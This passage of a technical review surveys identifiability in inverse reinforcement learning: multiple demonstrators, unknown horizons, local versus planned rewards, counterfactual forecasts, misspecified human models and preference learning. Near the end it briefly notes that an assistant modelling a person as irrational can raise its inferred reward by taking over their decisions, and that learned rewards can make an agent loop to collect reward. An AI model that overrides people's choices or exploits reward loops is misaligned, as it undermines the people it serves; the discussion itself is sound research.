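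A single demonstrator approaching a known deadline also makes choices at several horizons. In the last period, the choices and the known final payoff determine the reward except for one number per state. Earlier choices depend on more of the future, so if the reward stays the same over time, they restrict how these numbers can differ between states. Cao and colleagues prove that this identifies the reward up to a constant if the agent can reach every state in the same number of steps from the start, and if there are |S| sequences of actions whose expected discounted times in each state are linearly independent. In one of their examples, the agent can move from A to B or C, from B to A, and from C to B. Seven periods are enough there, because the loops through A take two and three steps, which lets the agent reach every state in the same number of steps. On the rectangular grid, every loop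 has an even number of steps, so no deadline is long enough.

### More demonstrators, and predictions that need less than the reward

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators identifies the reward if the state includes a variable that changes by itself, unaffected by the agent or by the rest of the state. This holds even though each further demonstrator adds |S||A| equations and only |S| unknowns. For a walker, the weather is such a variable. A bonus for every step taken in sunshine changes no choice, because the choice of street doesn't affect the weather. Watching walkers in cities with different climates therefore doesn't reveal the bonus. Many economic models include variables like this, such as customer demand or stock prices.

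An analyst who only wants to predict behaviour in a third environment may not need to know the reward. Adding that environment to the equations adds |S| unknown values. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward fitting the first two demonstrators gives the right policy in the third environment if and only if this addition raises the rank of the equations by exactly |S|. In that case, a third demonstrator would reveal nothing new about the reward.

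One application is a model of a firm that invests while its productivity changes at random. The model has 400 states, so identification would require a rank of 799, but the rank for two firms facing different amounts of randomness is 552. The condition for prediction nevertheless holds for a third firm with much more volatile productivity. If the reward is restricted to a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, an extended rank test shows that the two firms' choices determine the weights exactly.

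### Horizons that the analyst doesn't know

These theorems assume known discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts whose discount factors are unknown and who share a reward that depends only on the state. For each set of guessed discount factors, a rank condition determines whether no reward fits or only one does, up to a constant, though that reward can still be wrong.

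With two experts in a small test problem, Yao and colleagues found a unique reward for every pair of discount factors they tried. About 40 percent of these rewards led to large errors on new tasks. With three experts, they searched over discount factors in steps of 0.01 in each of three test problems, and found a reward that fitted only at the true discount factors.

Rawat and Rust cite this work as showing that experts with different horizons identify both the reward and the discount factors. That claim goes beyond the evidence, which is a search in three small problems. It also does not hold in general if the reward can depend on the action. Suppose three engine managers have discount factors of 0.9, 0.5 and 0, and the reward for replacement is 0 at any mileage. They would make the same choices with discount factors of 0.8, 0.45 and 0 if the reward for replacement were 0.29 lower at high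 mileage than at low mileage and the reward for keeping a high-mileage engine were 1.78 instead of 2.07.

### Learners that choose the environment

A learner can also deliberately vary the conditions under which it observes the expert. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) considers an expert who walks through a maze to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. In a fixed maze the expert visits the same goal every time, so even unlimited data would not reveal the other two. The paper's algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards. It picks the maze in which the best single policy would, on average over this distribution, fall furthest short of the optimal policy for each reward. This rule avoids using demonstrations to learn about squares that could not affect any decision. After three mazes the algorithm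 had located all the goals and most of the lava.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two grids that have the same kinds of squares in different layouts. Unlimited teaching in one grid leaves a strictly larger set of possible rewards than unlimited teaching in the other. A reward learned in the more informative grid works in both, but one learned in the less informative grid may fail in the other.

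Another person's behaviour can also be part of the environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader, such as a ranger patrol, commits to a policy and a follower, such as a poacher, responds to it. Watching the follower under one patrol pattern reveals only how the follower values each option on average under that pattern. The paper proves that in some games no single pattern reveals enough for the leader to choose well, even with unlimited data. If the leader varies the pattern deliberately, the remaining loss after K interactions shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, and no method can achieve a faster rate in general.

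### Why a local reward breaks these proofs

All the proofs about sequences of choices assume that the demonstrators planned with their whole reward. Suppose instead that they share a global reward g and a local reward l. Each still chooses like the equivalent planner, whose reward is g(s,a) + l(s,a) − D(s). But the surprise D(s) depends on q, which changes with the environment and the discount factor, so the equivalent planners don't share a reward even though the demonstrators do.

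Sometimes the equations then have no solution, so the analyst can tell that something is wrong. In the engine example with two discount factors, however, the equations have a solution whatever the local reward is. The analyst would generally get a perfect fit and infer a wrong reward, with no sign of the error.

The variation is still useful if the analyst compares log odds instead, because a local reward that stays the same cancels out. Travellers with different destinations are a convenient case.

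### Several destinations

Suppose the states are street corners, each street a leads with certainty to a known corner s′ₐ, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). Let V₁ and V₂ be the global value functions of travellers to destinations 1 and 2. As Oyama notes, exp V then solves a linear system whose matrix contains only the global rewards. Changing the destination changes only the entry that marks where the trip ends.

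For travellers to destination 1, the log odds of street a against street b at corner s are

g(s,a) + l(s,a) − g(s,b) − l(s,b) + V₁(s′ₐ) − V₁(s′_b)

Subtracting the log odds for destination 2 removes both rewards. With Δ = V₁ − V₂, this leaves

log[π₁(a|s)/π₁(b|s)] − log[π₂(a|s)/π₂(b|s)] = Δ(s′ₐ) − Δ(s′_b)

The data therefore determine the difference in Δ between any two corners that travellers can reach in one step from the same place. If chains of such pairs connect all the corners, the data determine Δ everywhere up to an additive constant.

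Next comes the step that brings in the unobserved policy q₁, which travellers to destination 1 would follow if there were no local reward. The soft Bellman equation for destination 2 is exp V₂(s) = Σₐ exp{g(s,a) + V₂(s′ₐ)}. Replacing V₂ with V₁ − Δ and dividing by exp V₁(s) turns each term on the right into q₁(a|s) exp{−Δ(s′ₐ)}. Multiplying by exp Δ(s) then gives

Σₐ q₁(a|s) exp{Δ(s) − Δ(s′ₐ)} = 1

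In *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) prove a similar relation for two discounted problems that differ only in their rewards. The difference between the problems' value functions solves its own soft Bellman equation, weighted by the policy from one of the problems.

The unknown constant in Δ cancels in this equation, so the only unknowns are the probabilities q₁(a|s). They must also sum to one. Each further destination adds another linear equation of the same form, with its own Δ. At a corner with |A| streets, |A| destinations give |A| equations, and these fix q₁ if none of them is a combination of the others. The local reward is then

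l(s,a) = log π₁(a|s) − log q₁(a|s) + k(s)

where k(s) is the usual unknown constant for each state. The analyst has not assumed anything about how g or l depends on trees, distance or any other feature.

With only two destinations, the equation still provides a test. If there is no local reward, π₁ equals q₁, so substituting the observed π₁ into the sum must give 1. With a local reward, the sum is exp{D₂(s) − D₁(s)}, where D₁ and D₂ measure how much better the corner turns out than travellers to each destination had planned. The test therefore detects a local reward when it surprises one group more than the other.

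### A numerical check

In a small network, the first junction has streets to corners A and X. Corner A has streets to X and to corner Y. X and Y each have a street to the station and a street to the library. All global rewards are zero except that of the long street from X to the library, which is −log 3. Trees on the street from A to X are worth log 3, and travellers see them only from A.

Travellers to the station plan as if X and Y were equally good, so q₁ gives each street out of A a probability of 1/2. The trees raise the probability of X to 3/4. Travellers to the library plan to take X with probability 1/4, and the trees raise this to 1/2. The table compares both groups with travellers who account for the trees when they plan. The last column gives the sum at A with the observed π₁ in place of q₁.

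| Explanation | Heads for A, station | Heads for A, library | Takes X from A, station | Takes X from A, library | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees seen only from A | 2/3 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| Trees planned for | 4/5 | 6/7 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Trees planned for, unpleasant street to A (−log 2) | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

When the station is the only destination, the first and last explanations lead to the same choices. Adding the library as a destination makes it possible to tell them apart, because an unpleasant street reduces the odds of heading for A by the same factor for both groups, whereas ignoring the trees does not.

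An analyst with the data in the first row can recover the trees. At A, the odds of X against Y are 3 for the station and 1 for the library, so Δ(X) − Δ(Y) = log 3. At the first junction, the odds of A against X are 2 and 4, so Δ(A) − Δ(X) = −log 2. It follows that Δ(A) − Δ(Y) = log 1.5, and the two equations for q₁ at A are

q₁(X) + q₁(Y) = 1 and 0.5 q₁(X) + 1.5 q₁(Y) = 1

The solution is 1/2 for each street, which is what the travellers had planned. The trees have raised the odds of X from 1 to 3, so their local reward is log 3.

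### What the comparison requires

The global and local rewards must be the same for every destination. People walking to a park may like trees more than people walking to a station, and that difference would appear in Δ as if it came from the road ahead. Comparing trips by the same people is safer, although even they may care less about trees when they have a train to catch.

At a corner with two streets, the choice probabilities must also differ between the two destinations. With more streets, no destination's probabilities can be a weighted sum of those for the others. The analyst can check this on the observed choices, because multiplying by exp l and rescaling doesn't change whether it holds. A crossroads where people can also turn back has four possible actions, so it needs four destinations that meet this condition.

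The equation compares Δ at a corner with Δ at the next corners, so a chain of links must connect the corners. In the example, the first junction links A and X because both can be reached from it. A perfectly rectangular grid has no links between the two colours of corner, which leaves one unknown offset for each extra destination. If the corners are varied enough, these offsets can be recovered when there is one more destination than there are streets. In a grid with only a few diagonal streets, the chain between two neighbouring corners may be long, and sampling errors add up along it.

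Oyama's own model uses streets as states, so the reward for a turn can depend on the street the traveller came from. If it does, for example because people dislike turning back, streets leaving different junctions are never linked and the comparison fails.

The derivation also assumes no discounting and the same shock scale in planning and choosing. If travellers in the example planned for the trees but had a discount factor of ½, the sum at A would be 0.83. A sum other than 1 therefore rules out undiscounted planning with the whole reward, but does not by itself show that the trees surprised them. With more destinations than streets, the analyst has extra equations for checking the model.

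Even when all of this holds, the global reward is identified only up to shaping. Once q₁ is known, the logit rule gives g(s,a) = log q₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − V₁(s′ₐ), and the analyst can still choose V₁ freely. Observing more destinations doesn't remove this freedom, because shaping adds the same amount to every route of a given trip. The free dimensions fall from |S|(|A| + 1) to 2|S|, with |S| for shaping g and |S| for the constants in l. An analyst can learn that the trees surprised people and how much they changed the odds at A, but not whether people dislike the street into A or all the streets out of it.

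## Which predictions and uses depend on the split

An analyst who can't recover a reward may still be able to answer the question they needed it for. For example, a city that plans to close a street needs to know where people will walk afterwards. If every reward that fits people's past choices gives the same forecast, the city doesn't need to know which one is right.

### Forecasts that don't need the reward

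Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out which forecasts have this property for agents who plan with their whole reward. Let r₀ be the list of the anchor action's rewards, one for each state, and r_a the same list for another action a. Every reward that fits the choices then has the form

r_a = M_a r₀ + b_a, with M_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP₀)⁻¹

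P_a is the table of transition probabilities under action a, I is the identity matrix, and b_a depends only on the choice probabilities, the transitions and γ. All the ambiguity is in r₀. A counterfactual is identified if r₀ has no effect on the predicted choices. When a change multiplies the rewards of action a by a matrix H_a and adds known amounts, this happens exactly if

H_a M_a = M̃_a H₀

for every action, where M̃_a is M_a computed with the new transitions.

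A fixed bonus or tax passes the test because the known amounts do not appear in the condition. Removing an action also passes, as long as the remaining actions lead where they did before. Choices reveal the difference in long-run value between always taking action a and always taking the anchor, and a fixed bonus changes this difference by a known amount. The effect of a percentage change, however, depends on the level of the reward, which choices don't reveal.

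Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market. Its true entry cost is 9. An analyst has to fix part of the reward, and might assume either that a firm gets nothing for its equipment when it leaves or that an active firm has no fixed costs. Both assumptions are false, but the reward estimated under either one reproduces the firm's choices exactly. The table shows how often an inactive firm enters when demand is low.

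| Rewards used | Entry cost | No subsidy | Subsidy of 0.9 | Subsidy of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 9 | 73.0% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Equipment assumed worthless on exit | −0.5 | 73.0% | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| Fixed costs assumed to be zero | 113.5 | 73.0% | 80.3% | 99.8% |

The two subsidies are equal, since 10 percent of 9 is 0.9. But if the model assumes that equipment is worthless on exit, entry looks less attractive, and the model can fit the observed entry only with a negative entry cost. Cutting a negative cost by 10 percent moves it closer to zero, which makes entry less attractive, so the model predicts that the subsidy will reduce entry when it would actually increase it.

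The same thing happens with real data on American farmland. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated farmers' rewards once with a conventional assumption about the cost of leaving land out of crops, and once with land prices in place of that assumption. Both versions gave a long-run elasticity of cropland to crop returns of 0.57, but for a change resembling a fertilizer tax, the conventional version predicted 32 percent more cropland and the land-price version predicted 16 percent less. The conventional version left out the benefit of resting land for a year, so the tax worked like a subsidy in that version.

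The difference in value between two policies can also be calculated without an anchor. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the log of the policy gives this difference exactly, because shaping adds the same amount to both values. The same method gives the value an agent would gain or lose if some options were removed, such as treatments a hospital stops offering. As before, the transitions and discount factor must stay the same.

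### When actions lead somewhere new

Rewards that predict the same choices in one environment can predict different choices in another, as with the two engine anchors. This happens because a shaping term still adds or subtracts reward based on where an action led in the original environment.

In the two-junction network, travellers head for A with probability 2/3 and then take x with probability 3/4. Suppose they plan with their whole reward, and the city reroutes the street to B so that it also ends at A. Three rewards that fit the old choices now give different forecasts for the original street to A:

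| Reward inferred from the old choices | Takes the original street to A |
|---|---|
| log 1.5 on x and −log 2 on y | 1/2 |
| log 3 on x and −log 2 on the street to A | 1/3 |
| Log of the old choice probabilities | 2/3 |

The last forecast is that people will keep their old habits even though both streets now lead to the same place.

A change in transitions is harmless only if it leaves every M_a the same, which is rare. Restrictions on the reward can help. In the entry example, the analyst knows how operating profits depend on demand, so the forecast of what happens when demand fluctuates differently is the same under either false assumption.

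Another remedy is to compare several environments, as described earlier. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that chooses the transitions expected to be most informative. The learned reward transfers to all the available transitions, and to new ones with an error that depends on what the demonstrations did not cover. Like the earlier comparisons, the method requires full planning.

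### Forecasts that change when part of the reward is local

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also assume full planning in their guarantees. The next table compares the traveller who sees the trees on x only from A with the equivalent forward-looking agent. Both make the same choices before any change. Each entry is the probability of heading for A.

| Change | Trees local | Equivalent planner |
|---|---|---|
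| None | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Close y | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| Close x | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Double exp l on x, visible only from A | 2/3 | 7/9 |
| Add log 2 to x, known in advance | 3/4 | 7/9 |
| Add log 2 to both x and y, known in advance | 4/5 | 4/5 |

For the traveller with the local reward, closing y reduces exp V(A) from 2 to 1. This equals exp V(B), so the traveller chooses A with probability 1/2. For the planner, x contributes 1.5 to exp V(A) and y contributes 0.5, so closing y leaves 1.5 and the probability of choosing A is 1.5/2.5 = 3/5.

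Doubling exp l on x raises the local reward from log 3 to log 6. The traveller doesn't foresee this, so still heads for A with probability 2/3. For the planner, exp V(A) rises to 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, so the probability of heading for A is 3.5/4.5 = 7/9. Once at A, both take x with probability 6/7.

A small bonus on x raises V(A) by the bonus times the agent's expected probability of taking x. That probability is 1/2 for the traveller and 3/4 for the planner, so the two respond differently even to a bonus they both know about. If the bonus is the same on every street out of A, these expectations don't affect the increase in V(A). Forecasts about a junction from which every street leads straight to the destination don't depend on the split either.

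Every planned-for reward that fits the old choices gives the same forecasts, 3/5 after y closes and 7/9 after the doubling, whichever anchor the analyst picks. Both forecasts are wrong for the traveller, but trying several anchors would not reveal this, so an analyst could think that closing a street and adding a fixed amount are safe changes to forecast. The forecasts for closures also assume that people hear about them before leaving. If people find out only at A, both kinds of traveller still head there with probability 2/3.

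A local reward also distorts the comparison of policies. If the trees count as a benefit, always going through x is worth log 3, or 1.10, more than always going through B. The log of the choice probabilities gives a difference of only log 1.5, or 0.41. This is too low by log 2, which is D(A), the amount by which A turns out better than planned. Comparisons between policies that differ only after reaching A are still correct.

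### Helping the traveller

Suppose a navigation assistant chooses the route for the traveller. If it plans with g + l, it values A at log 4 and goes there with probability 4/5, more often than the traveller would. This helps if the traveller enjoys the trees and had merely failed to plan for them, but not if the local reward is a passing impulse. For example, instead of trees, street x might have a bakery that a traveller on a diet would prefer to avoid.

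The next table gives the average value of a trip, including the shocks. We assume the assistant sees the shocks as they occur. Only one of the two value columns includes the local reward.

| Who chooses | Local reward counts | Local reward does not count |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller | 1.56 | 1.01 |
| An assistant that plans with g + l | 1.61 | 0.95 |
| An assistant that plans with g alone | 1.46 | 1.10 |

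Each assistant improves on the traveller's own choices in one column and does worse in the other. An assistant that used the equivalent planner's reward would copy the traveller while the network stayed the same. After y closed, it would head for A with probability 3/5. The right probability is 3/4 if the local reward counts and 1/2 if it does not, so the assistant would be wrong either way.

Under the conditions set out earlier, comparing destinations can reveal how much the trees or the bakery changed the odds at A, but not which column of the table is right. The traveller could be described as someone who values g + l and plans badly, or as someone who values only g and gives in to temptation at junctions. Both descriptions predict the same choices in every network.

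### Preferences and errors in planning

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this problem is general. Any reward fits any behaviour under some planner, so a machine given only the behaviour has no protection against serious mistakes. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever the machine does, some reward that fits the behaviour would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

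Preferring simple explanations does not determine even the sign of the reward. A person who maximises a reward acts exactly like one who minimises its negative, and the second description is hardly longer than the first. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would find reasonable is complicated. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This claim is a conjecture supported by examples, and they prove only that the unreasonable explanations are simple.

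In one example, a poker player, Alice, has a very strong hand. Her opponent Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and call because the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and call because she takes his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards. Her rewards in the two cases are exact opposites. Someone who could see how she reached the decision might be able to tell which reward she has.

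People regularly judge one another's mistakes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they can do this only because they share assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough, with the rest learned from data. An assistant also needs these assumptions because, once it models a person as less than fully rational, it can raise the reward it has inferred for them by taking over their decisions, as the assistant that plans with g + l does at the first junction.

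According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers have mainly tried to supply such assumptions by adding details of human behaviour to the model by hand or by learning the model from data.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the first approach to language models that play a repeated game with a partner. It estimates their preferences together with a discount factor, a tendency to repeat earlier choices, occasional lapses, and a mixture of full planning and planning one step ahead. A model could contribute little because it gives little weight to its partner's payoff or because it doesn't plan far ahead. Estimating everything together carries this uncertainty into the estimated preferences.

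*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) comes closer to the case of the trees. Its decision-makers plan with a simplified picture that leaves out some objects in the scene. The method adds up the probability of the observed behaviour over all the pictures the decision-maker might have used, and looks for the attention biases that make it most likely. The paper offers only preliminary answers on when behaviour identifies these biases.

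Researchers need cases with known rewards to learn the model from data. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses such cases to learn how behaviour relates to rewards, then applies the result where the reward is unknown. An analyst could pay people to reach targets in a test network and see which features they overlook. This works only if people overlook the same features when they walk for their own reasons.

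*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies people who compare two options at a time. The log odds of preferring option i to option j are β(v_i − v_j) + η, where v is the reward, β is the attention paid to it, and η is a default leaning towards one option. For any rewards and any degrees of attention, some set of defaults fits the comparisons exactly, so more data of the same kind would not determine the rewards. The defaults account for whatever the assumed reward leaves unexplained, as the local reward does in Oyama's model.

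### A wrong model of the demonstrator

An analyst has to assume a model of how the demonstrator plans, and that model will be at least slightly wrong. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which a robot infers rewards from people with various biases. Using the wrong model of the bias damaged the inference far more than the bias itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. A robot that assumes noisy but far-sighted planning infers that the two rewards are similar.

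Mistakes about which options a person could consider have a similar effect. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper cannot judge a cheaper product on its merits and buys the one in flashy packaging. A robot unaware of this infers that the shopper values the packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, under the true reward, of the options the robot assumes were available, so the robot shifts its beliefs towards the opposite reward. Other mistakes about the options do much less damage.

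If the trees are really local, the earlier inference that the street to A is unpleasant is an error of this type, and a city that relied on it might repair a street that nobody dislikes. Tran and colleagues warn about this error in route-choice research, where a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out.

Theorists differ in how much they emphasise the harm a small modelling error can do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the reward. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct small biases with arbitrarily large effects, but they prove that the reward error is at most proportional to the model error under assumptions they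 consider reasonable.

When an action is rare, a small error in a model's predicted policy can imply a large error in reward. Suppose people take an action once in 1,000 times and a model predicts once in 10,000. The two policies are almost the same, but in a one-off choice the implied rewards differ by log 10, or about 2.30.

Mistaking a local reward for a planned one is a milder error in this respect. Apart from shaping, the inferred reward is wrong by D(s) in each state, and D(s) lies between the smallest and largest local rewards in that state. Small local rewards therefore cause small errors at each junction, though these can add up along a route.

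### Advantage mistaken for reward

Developers of language models and robots often learn a reward from people's judgements instead of their actions. They show people two short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and ask which is better. The usual method assumes that people compare the total reward within each segment.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that people also consider where a segment leads. In its example, each step has a reward of −1 and both segments last two steps, so their total rewards are equal. One segment follows the best route to the goal and the other ends up 4 units worse off. Most people would prefer the first. They seem to judge each step by its optimal advantage, A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s), where Q* and V* are the values when the agent acts as well as possible from then on.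 The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for all others. A learner that assumes people compare total reward will therefore learn the advantage and treat it as the reward.

The advantage is a shaped version of the reward, with Φ = −V*. Its counterpart in the logit model is log π(a|s). An agent trained on the exact advantage therefore learns the best policy for the original environment, and often learns it faster, because the best action already has the highest immediate reward. Knox and colleagues suggest that this is why the usual method works so well despite its poor account of human judgement. In a new environment, however, the advantage can give wrong results, as the log-policy did when the city rerouted the street to B.

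Estimation errors can cause problems even in the original environment. Adding a constant to the learned reward of every step doesn't change any comparison between segments of equal length, so the data don't determine this constant. But it can determine whether an agent tries to finish its task. If some loop has a positive total reward, the agent can keep collecting reward by repeating it forever, whereas if every loop has a negative total, the agent does better to stop. In 1,080 runs in small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues compared training an agent with the advantage as its reward to picking the action with the highest advantage. The results differed in 75 runs, and the loop totals correctly predicted which method would do better in 73 of them. Showing people segments that continue after the task has ended, with zero reward, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

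Later papers also criticize total reward but disagree about what should replace it. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that people judge unfinished behaviour by imagining how it will continue. *SP3O* (2026) objects that the advantage model requires judges to know or estimate the advantage of each action, and proposes a model between the total-reward and advantage models. The objection is relevant to a local reward because a judge who doesn't know about the trees on x can't credit the street to A for them.

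*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) accepts that advantage predicts human judgements better than total reward, but finds that it takes too much computation for realistic tasks. It simulates judgements of complete trajectories instead, where the two measures can agree. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that comparing advantages is the same as comparing total rewards if two segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no randomness.

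An analyst could therefore ask people who have walked both routes to compare the whole walk through x with the whole walk through B. Under the logit model for such comparisons, people who value the trees would prefer the walk through x by odds of three to one, while people drawn to them only on impulse would be evenly divided. The analyst would still be making the normative assumption that a judgement made afterwards is a better guide to what people want than the plan they set out with.

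## Simulated demonstrators whose rewards are known

Researchers can't check the reward they infer for a real person against the true one, so they test their methods on simulated demonstrators whose rewards they set. Oyama's test bears most directly on local reward, because some of its simulated travellers respond to a feature of the road only when they reach it.

### Travellers in the Sioux Falls network

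The travellers move through a standard test network modelled on Sioux Falls, South Dakota. Each link has a length and a capacity, and Oyama scaled the capacities so that the largest is 1. Each unit of length lowers the reward by 2.5, but capacity offsets part of that. In one dataset, the travellers plan for capacity, which offsets 0.5 per unit of length on the links with the largest capacity. In the other, they notice capacity only at the junction, where it offsets 2.0.

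For each dataset, Oyama simulated 1,000 trips between each of 24 pairs of origins and destinations, then split the 24,000 paths into ten samples of 2,400. Oyama fitted three models to each sample. One treats capacity as global, one treats it as local, and a combined model has a coefficient for each. The table gives average estimates over the ten samples, with standard errors in brackets.

| Travellers | Model | Length | Capacity, global | Capacity, local |
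|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for capacity | True values | −2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| | Global only | −2.49 (0.22) | 0.51 (0.10) | |
| | Local only | −1.87 (0.09) | | 0.10 (0.09) |
| | Combined | −2.50 (0.22) | 0.52 (0.10) | −0.05 (0.06) |
| See capacity at the junction | True values | −2.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| | Global only | −2.72 (0.14) | 0.78 (0.08) | |
| | Local only | −2.47 (0.10) | | 1.97 (0.13) |
| | Combined | −2.48 (0.13) | 0.03 (0.11) | 1.94 (0.12) |

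The combined model is correct for both datasets. It estimates the absent effect at −0.05 in one and 0.03 in the other, and neither estimate differs significantly from zero.

The two single models mislead in different ways when they are wrong. When capacity is purely local, the global model estimates a global effect of 0.78, almost ten standard errors from zero. An analyst who fitted only this model would be very confident that travellers plan for capacity. The model has one coefficient for both capacity in view, which matters a lot to these travellers, and capacity further on, which doesn't affect their plans, so its estimate falls between the two effects. When travellers do plan for capacity, the local model makes capacity look unimportant. It also estimates the effect of length as −1.87, which is weaker than the true effect on any road in the network, even the largest, where it is −2.0.

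Oyama started each search for the best coefficients from a model in which travellers plan for everything, with the local coefficients at zero. This model was wrong for the second dataset, but the search still found the right one. That was not guaranteed, since in the earlier example with single and double rows of trees, a global coefficient with the wrong sign fitted some of the choices equally well.

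### What the Sioux Falls test assumes

The combined model succeeded because the analyst knew nearly everything else about the travellers. The reward depends only on measured features, with the same coefficients on every link. Oyama also fixed the two shock scales, the discount factor and the penalty for U-turns at their true values. Capacity varies enough across the network, both in view and further ahead, to satisfy the rank condition near the true coefficients.

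The test therefore shows that the estimation works when the model is correct, but it can't show whether it is, because Oyama fitted the same equations that generated the paths.

A test of the model would use travellers who break one of its assumptions. If they disliked some streets for unmeasured reasons, as in the two-junction network, an analyst using the combined model could wrongly conclude that a feature the travellers plan for is purely local, and a larger sample would only make the analyst more confident in that conclusion.

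Fixing the planning scale carries a similar risk. In Oyama's example with five routes, the share of travellers who take the first street falls from 37 percent towards 27 percent as the scale rises from 1, even though the rewards stay the same.

The simulation also leaves out travellers who plan for part of the effect of capacity and feel the rest at the junction. Its local effect is large, and with a standard error of 0.12, the combined model would often fail to detect a local effect of 0.2 in a sample of this size.

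### A disabled ant

Machine-learning researchers have mostly asked whether a recovered reward still works after the environment changes. They learn a reward from demonstrations in one environment, use it to train a new agent in another, and score that agent by the true reward. In all the tests described below, the demonstrators plan with their whole reward.

In the best-known early example, *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) began with small random environments of 16 states and four actions, in which the demonstrator earns a reward of 1 for acting in one particular state and nothing elsewhere. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning recovered the true reward up to a constant when the learned reward could depend only on the state. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, the method recovered a shaped advantage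 instead, and an agent trained on that advantage under new transition probabilities did little better than one acting at random.

Fu and colleagues then taught a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to run forwards, and shrank and disabled its two front legs so that the old gait no longer worked. An agent trained on the state-only reward learned to turn and crawl with its hind legs, and scored 130.3 on average over five runs. Copying the original policy gave −58.8, and training on the true reward gave 315.5. The learned reward thus carried over much better than the policy did, but training on it gave less than half the score of training on the true reward.

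Later results on the same task varied. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 follow-up, reports scores close to the expert's in all five trials with a crippled ant. *f-IRL* (2020) repeated the experiment with 16 demonstrations but could not reproduce the performance that Fu and colleagues had reported for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. The ant's score evidently depends a good deal on the implementation, so it is a poor measure of how well a method identifies a reward.

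### Several experts with the same reward

Rolland and colleagues gave the same reward to experts in different conditions, and used the theorems about multiple experts to predict when inverse reinforcement learning would recover that reward.

| Environment | States | What differed between experts | Reward recovered up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random transitions, 100 draws | 18 | Transition probabilities | Yes |
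| Grid | 100 | Randomness of movement, or the discount factor | Yes |
| Grid with wind | 400 | How often the wind blew each way | No |
| Investing firm | 400 | Volatility of productivity | Only with three known features |

Two discount factors left the reward ambiguous on the endless chessboard grid described earlier, but they remove the ambiguity on the simulated grid because it has edges. An agent that tries to step over an edge stays where it is, so from an edge square it can reach both colours in one step.

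In the windy grid, the wind changes independently of the agent, so no number of experts can reveal the whole reward. Each additional expert up to the fourth narrowed the set of possible rewards, and more experts did not narrow it further. The reward inferred from four experts was still wrong, but an agent trained on it behaved optimally under a new pattern of wind. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of experts needed is related to the number of wind directions.

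These experiments assume that the analyst has the experts' optimal policies, so they mainly check the algebra. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* sets a harder task. In each round, the learner chooses an environment and sees a single trajectory from a simulated expert. After a warm-up that uses a third of the demonstrations, it chooses environments by a standard measure of how much information the data contain. This rule performed best among the valid rules compared. One score is the error in the reward after removing any constant. Another is the worst shortfall in performance across the test environments, which is a stricter standard than success with one disabled ant.

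### Estimators that use an anchor action

Recent anchor methods are designed to recover the reward itself from a fixed record of choices. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) presents one called GLADIUS and tests it on a simulated version of Rust's bus problem. Mileage runs from 1 to 20. The cost of keeping an engine equals its mileage, replacing it costs 5, and the discount factor is 0.95. The data include 100 decisions per bus.

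GLADIUS carries out the anchor method with neural networks. One network learns choice-specific values Q that fit both the observed choices and the anchor's known reward. A second network predicts the average value of the next state, because the record contains only one of the states that could have followed each choice. Subtracting the discounted prediction from Q gives the reward. The analyst does not need to estimate the transition probabilities.

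The table shows the average percentage error in the recovered reward. Rust's method and ML-IRL, a maximum-likelihood method, use the true transition probabilities and the fact that costs rise linearly. SAmQ, IQ-Learn, behavioural cloning and GLADIUS use neither.

| Method | 50 buses | 1,000 buses | 5,000 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLADIUS | 3.44% | 0.52% | 0.12% |
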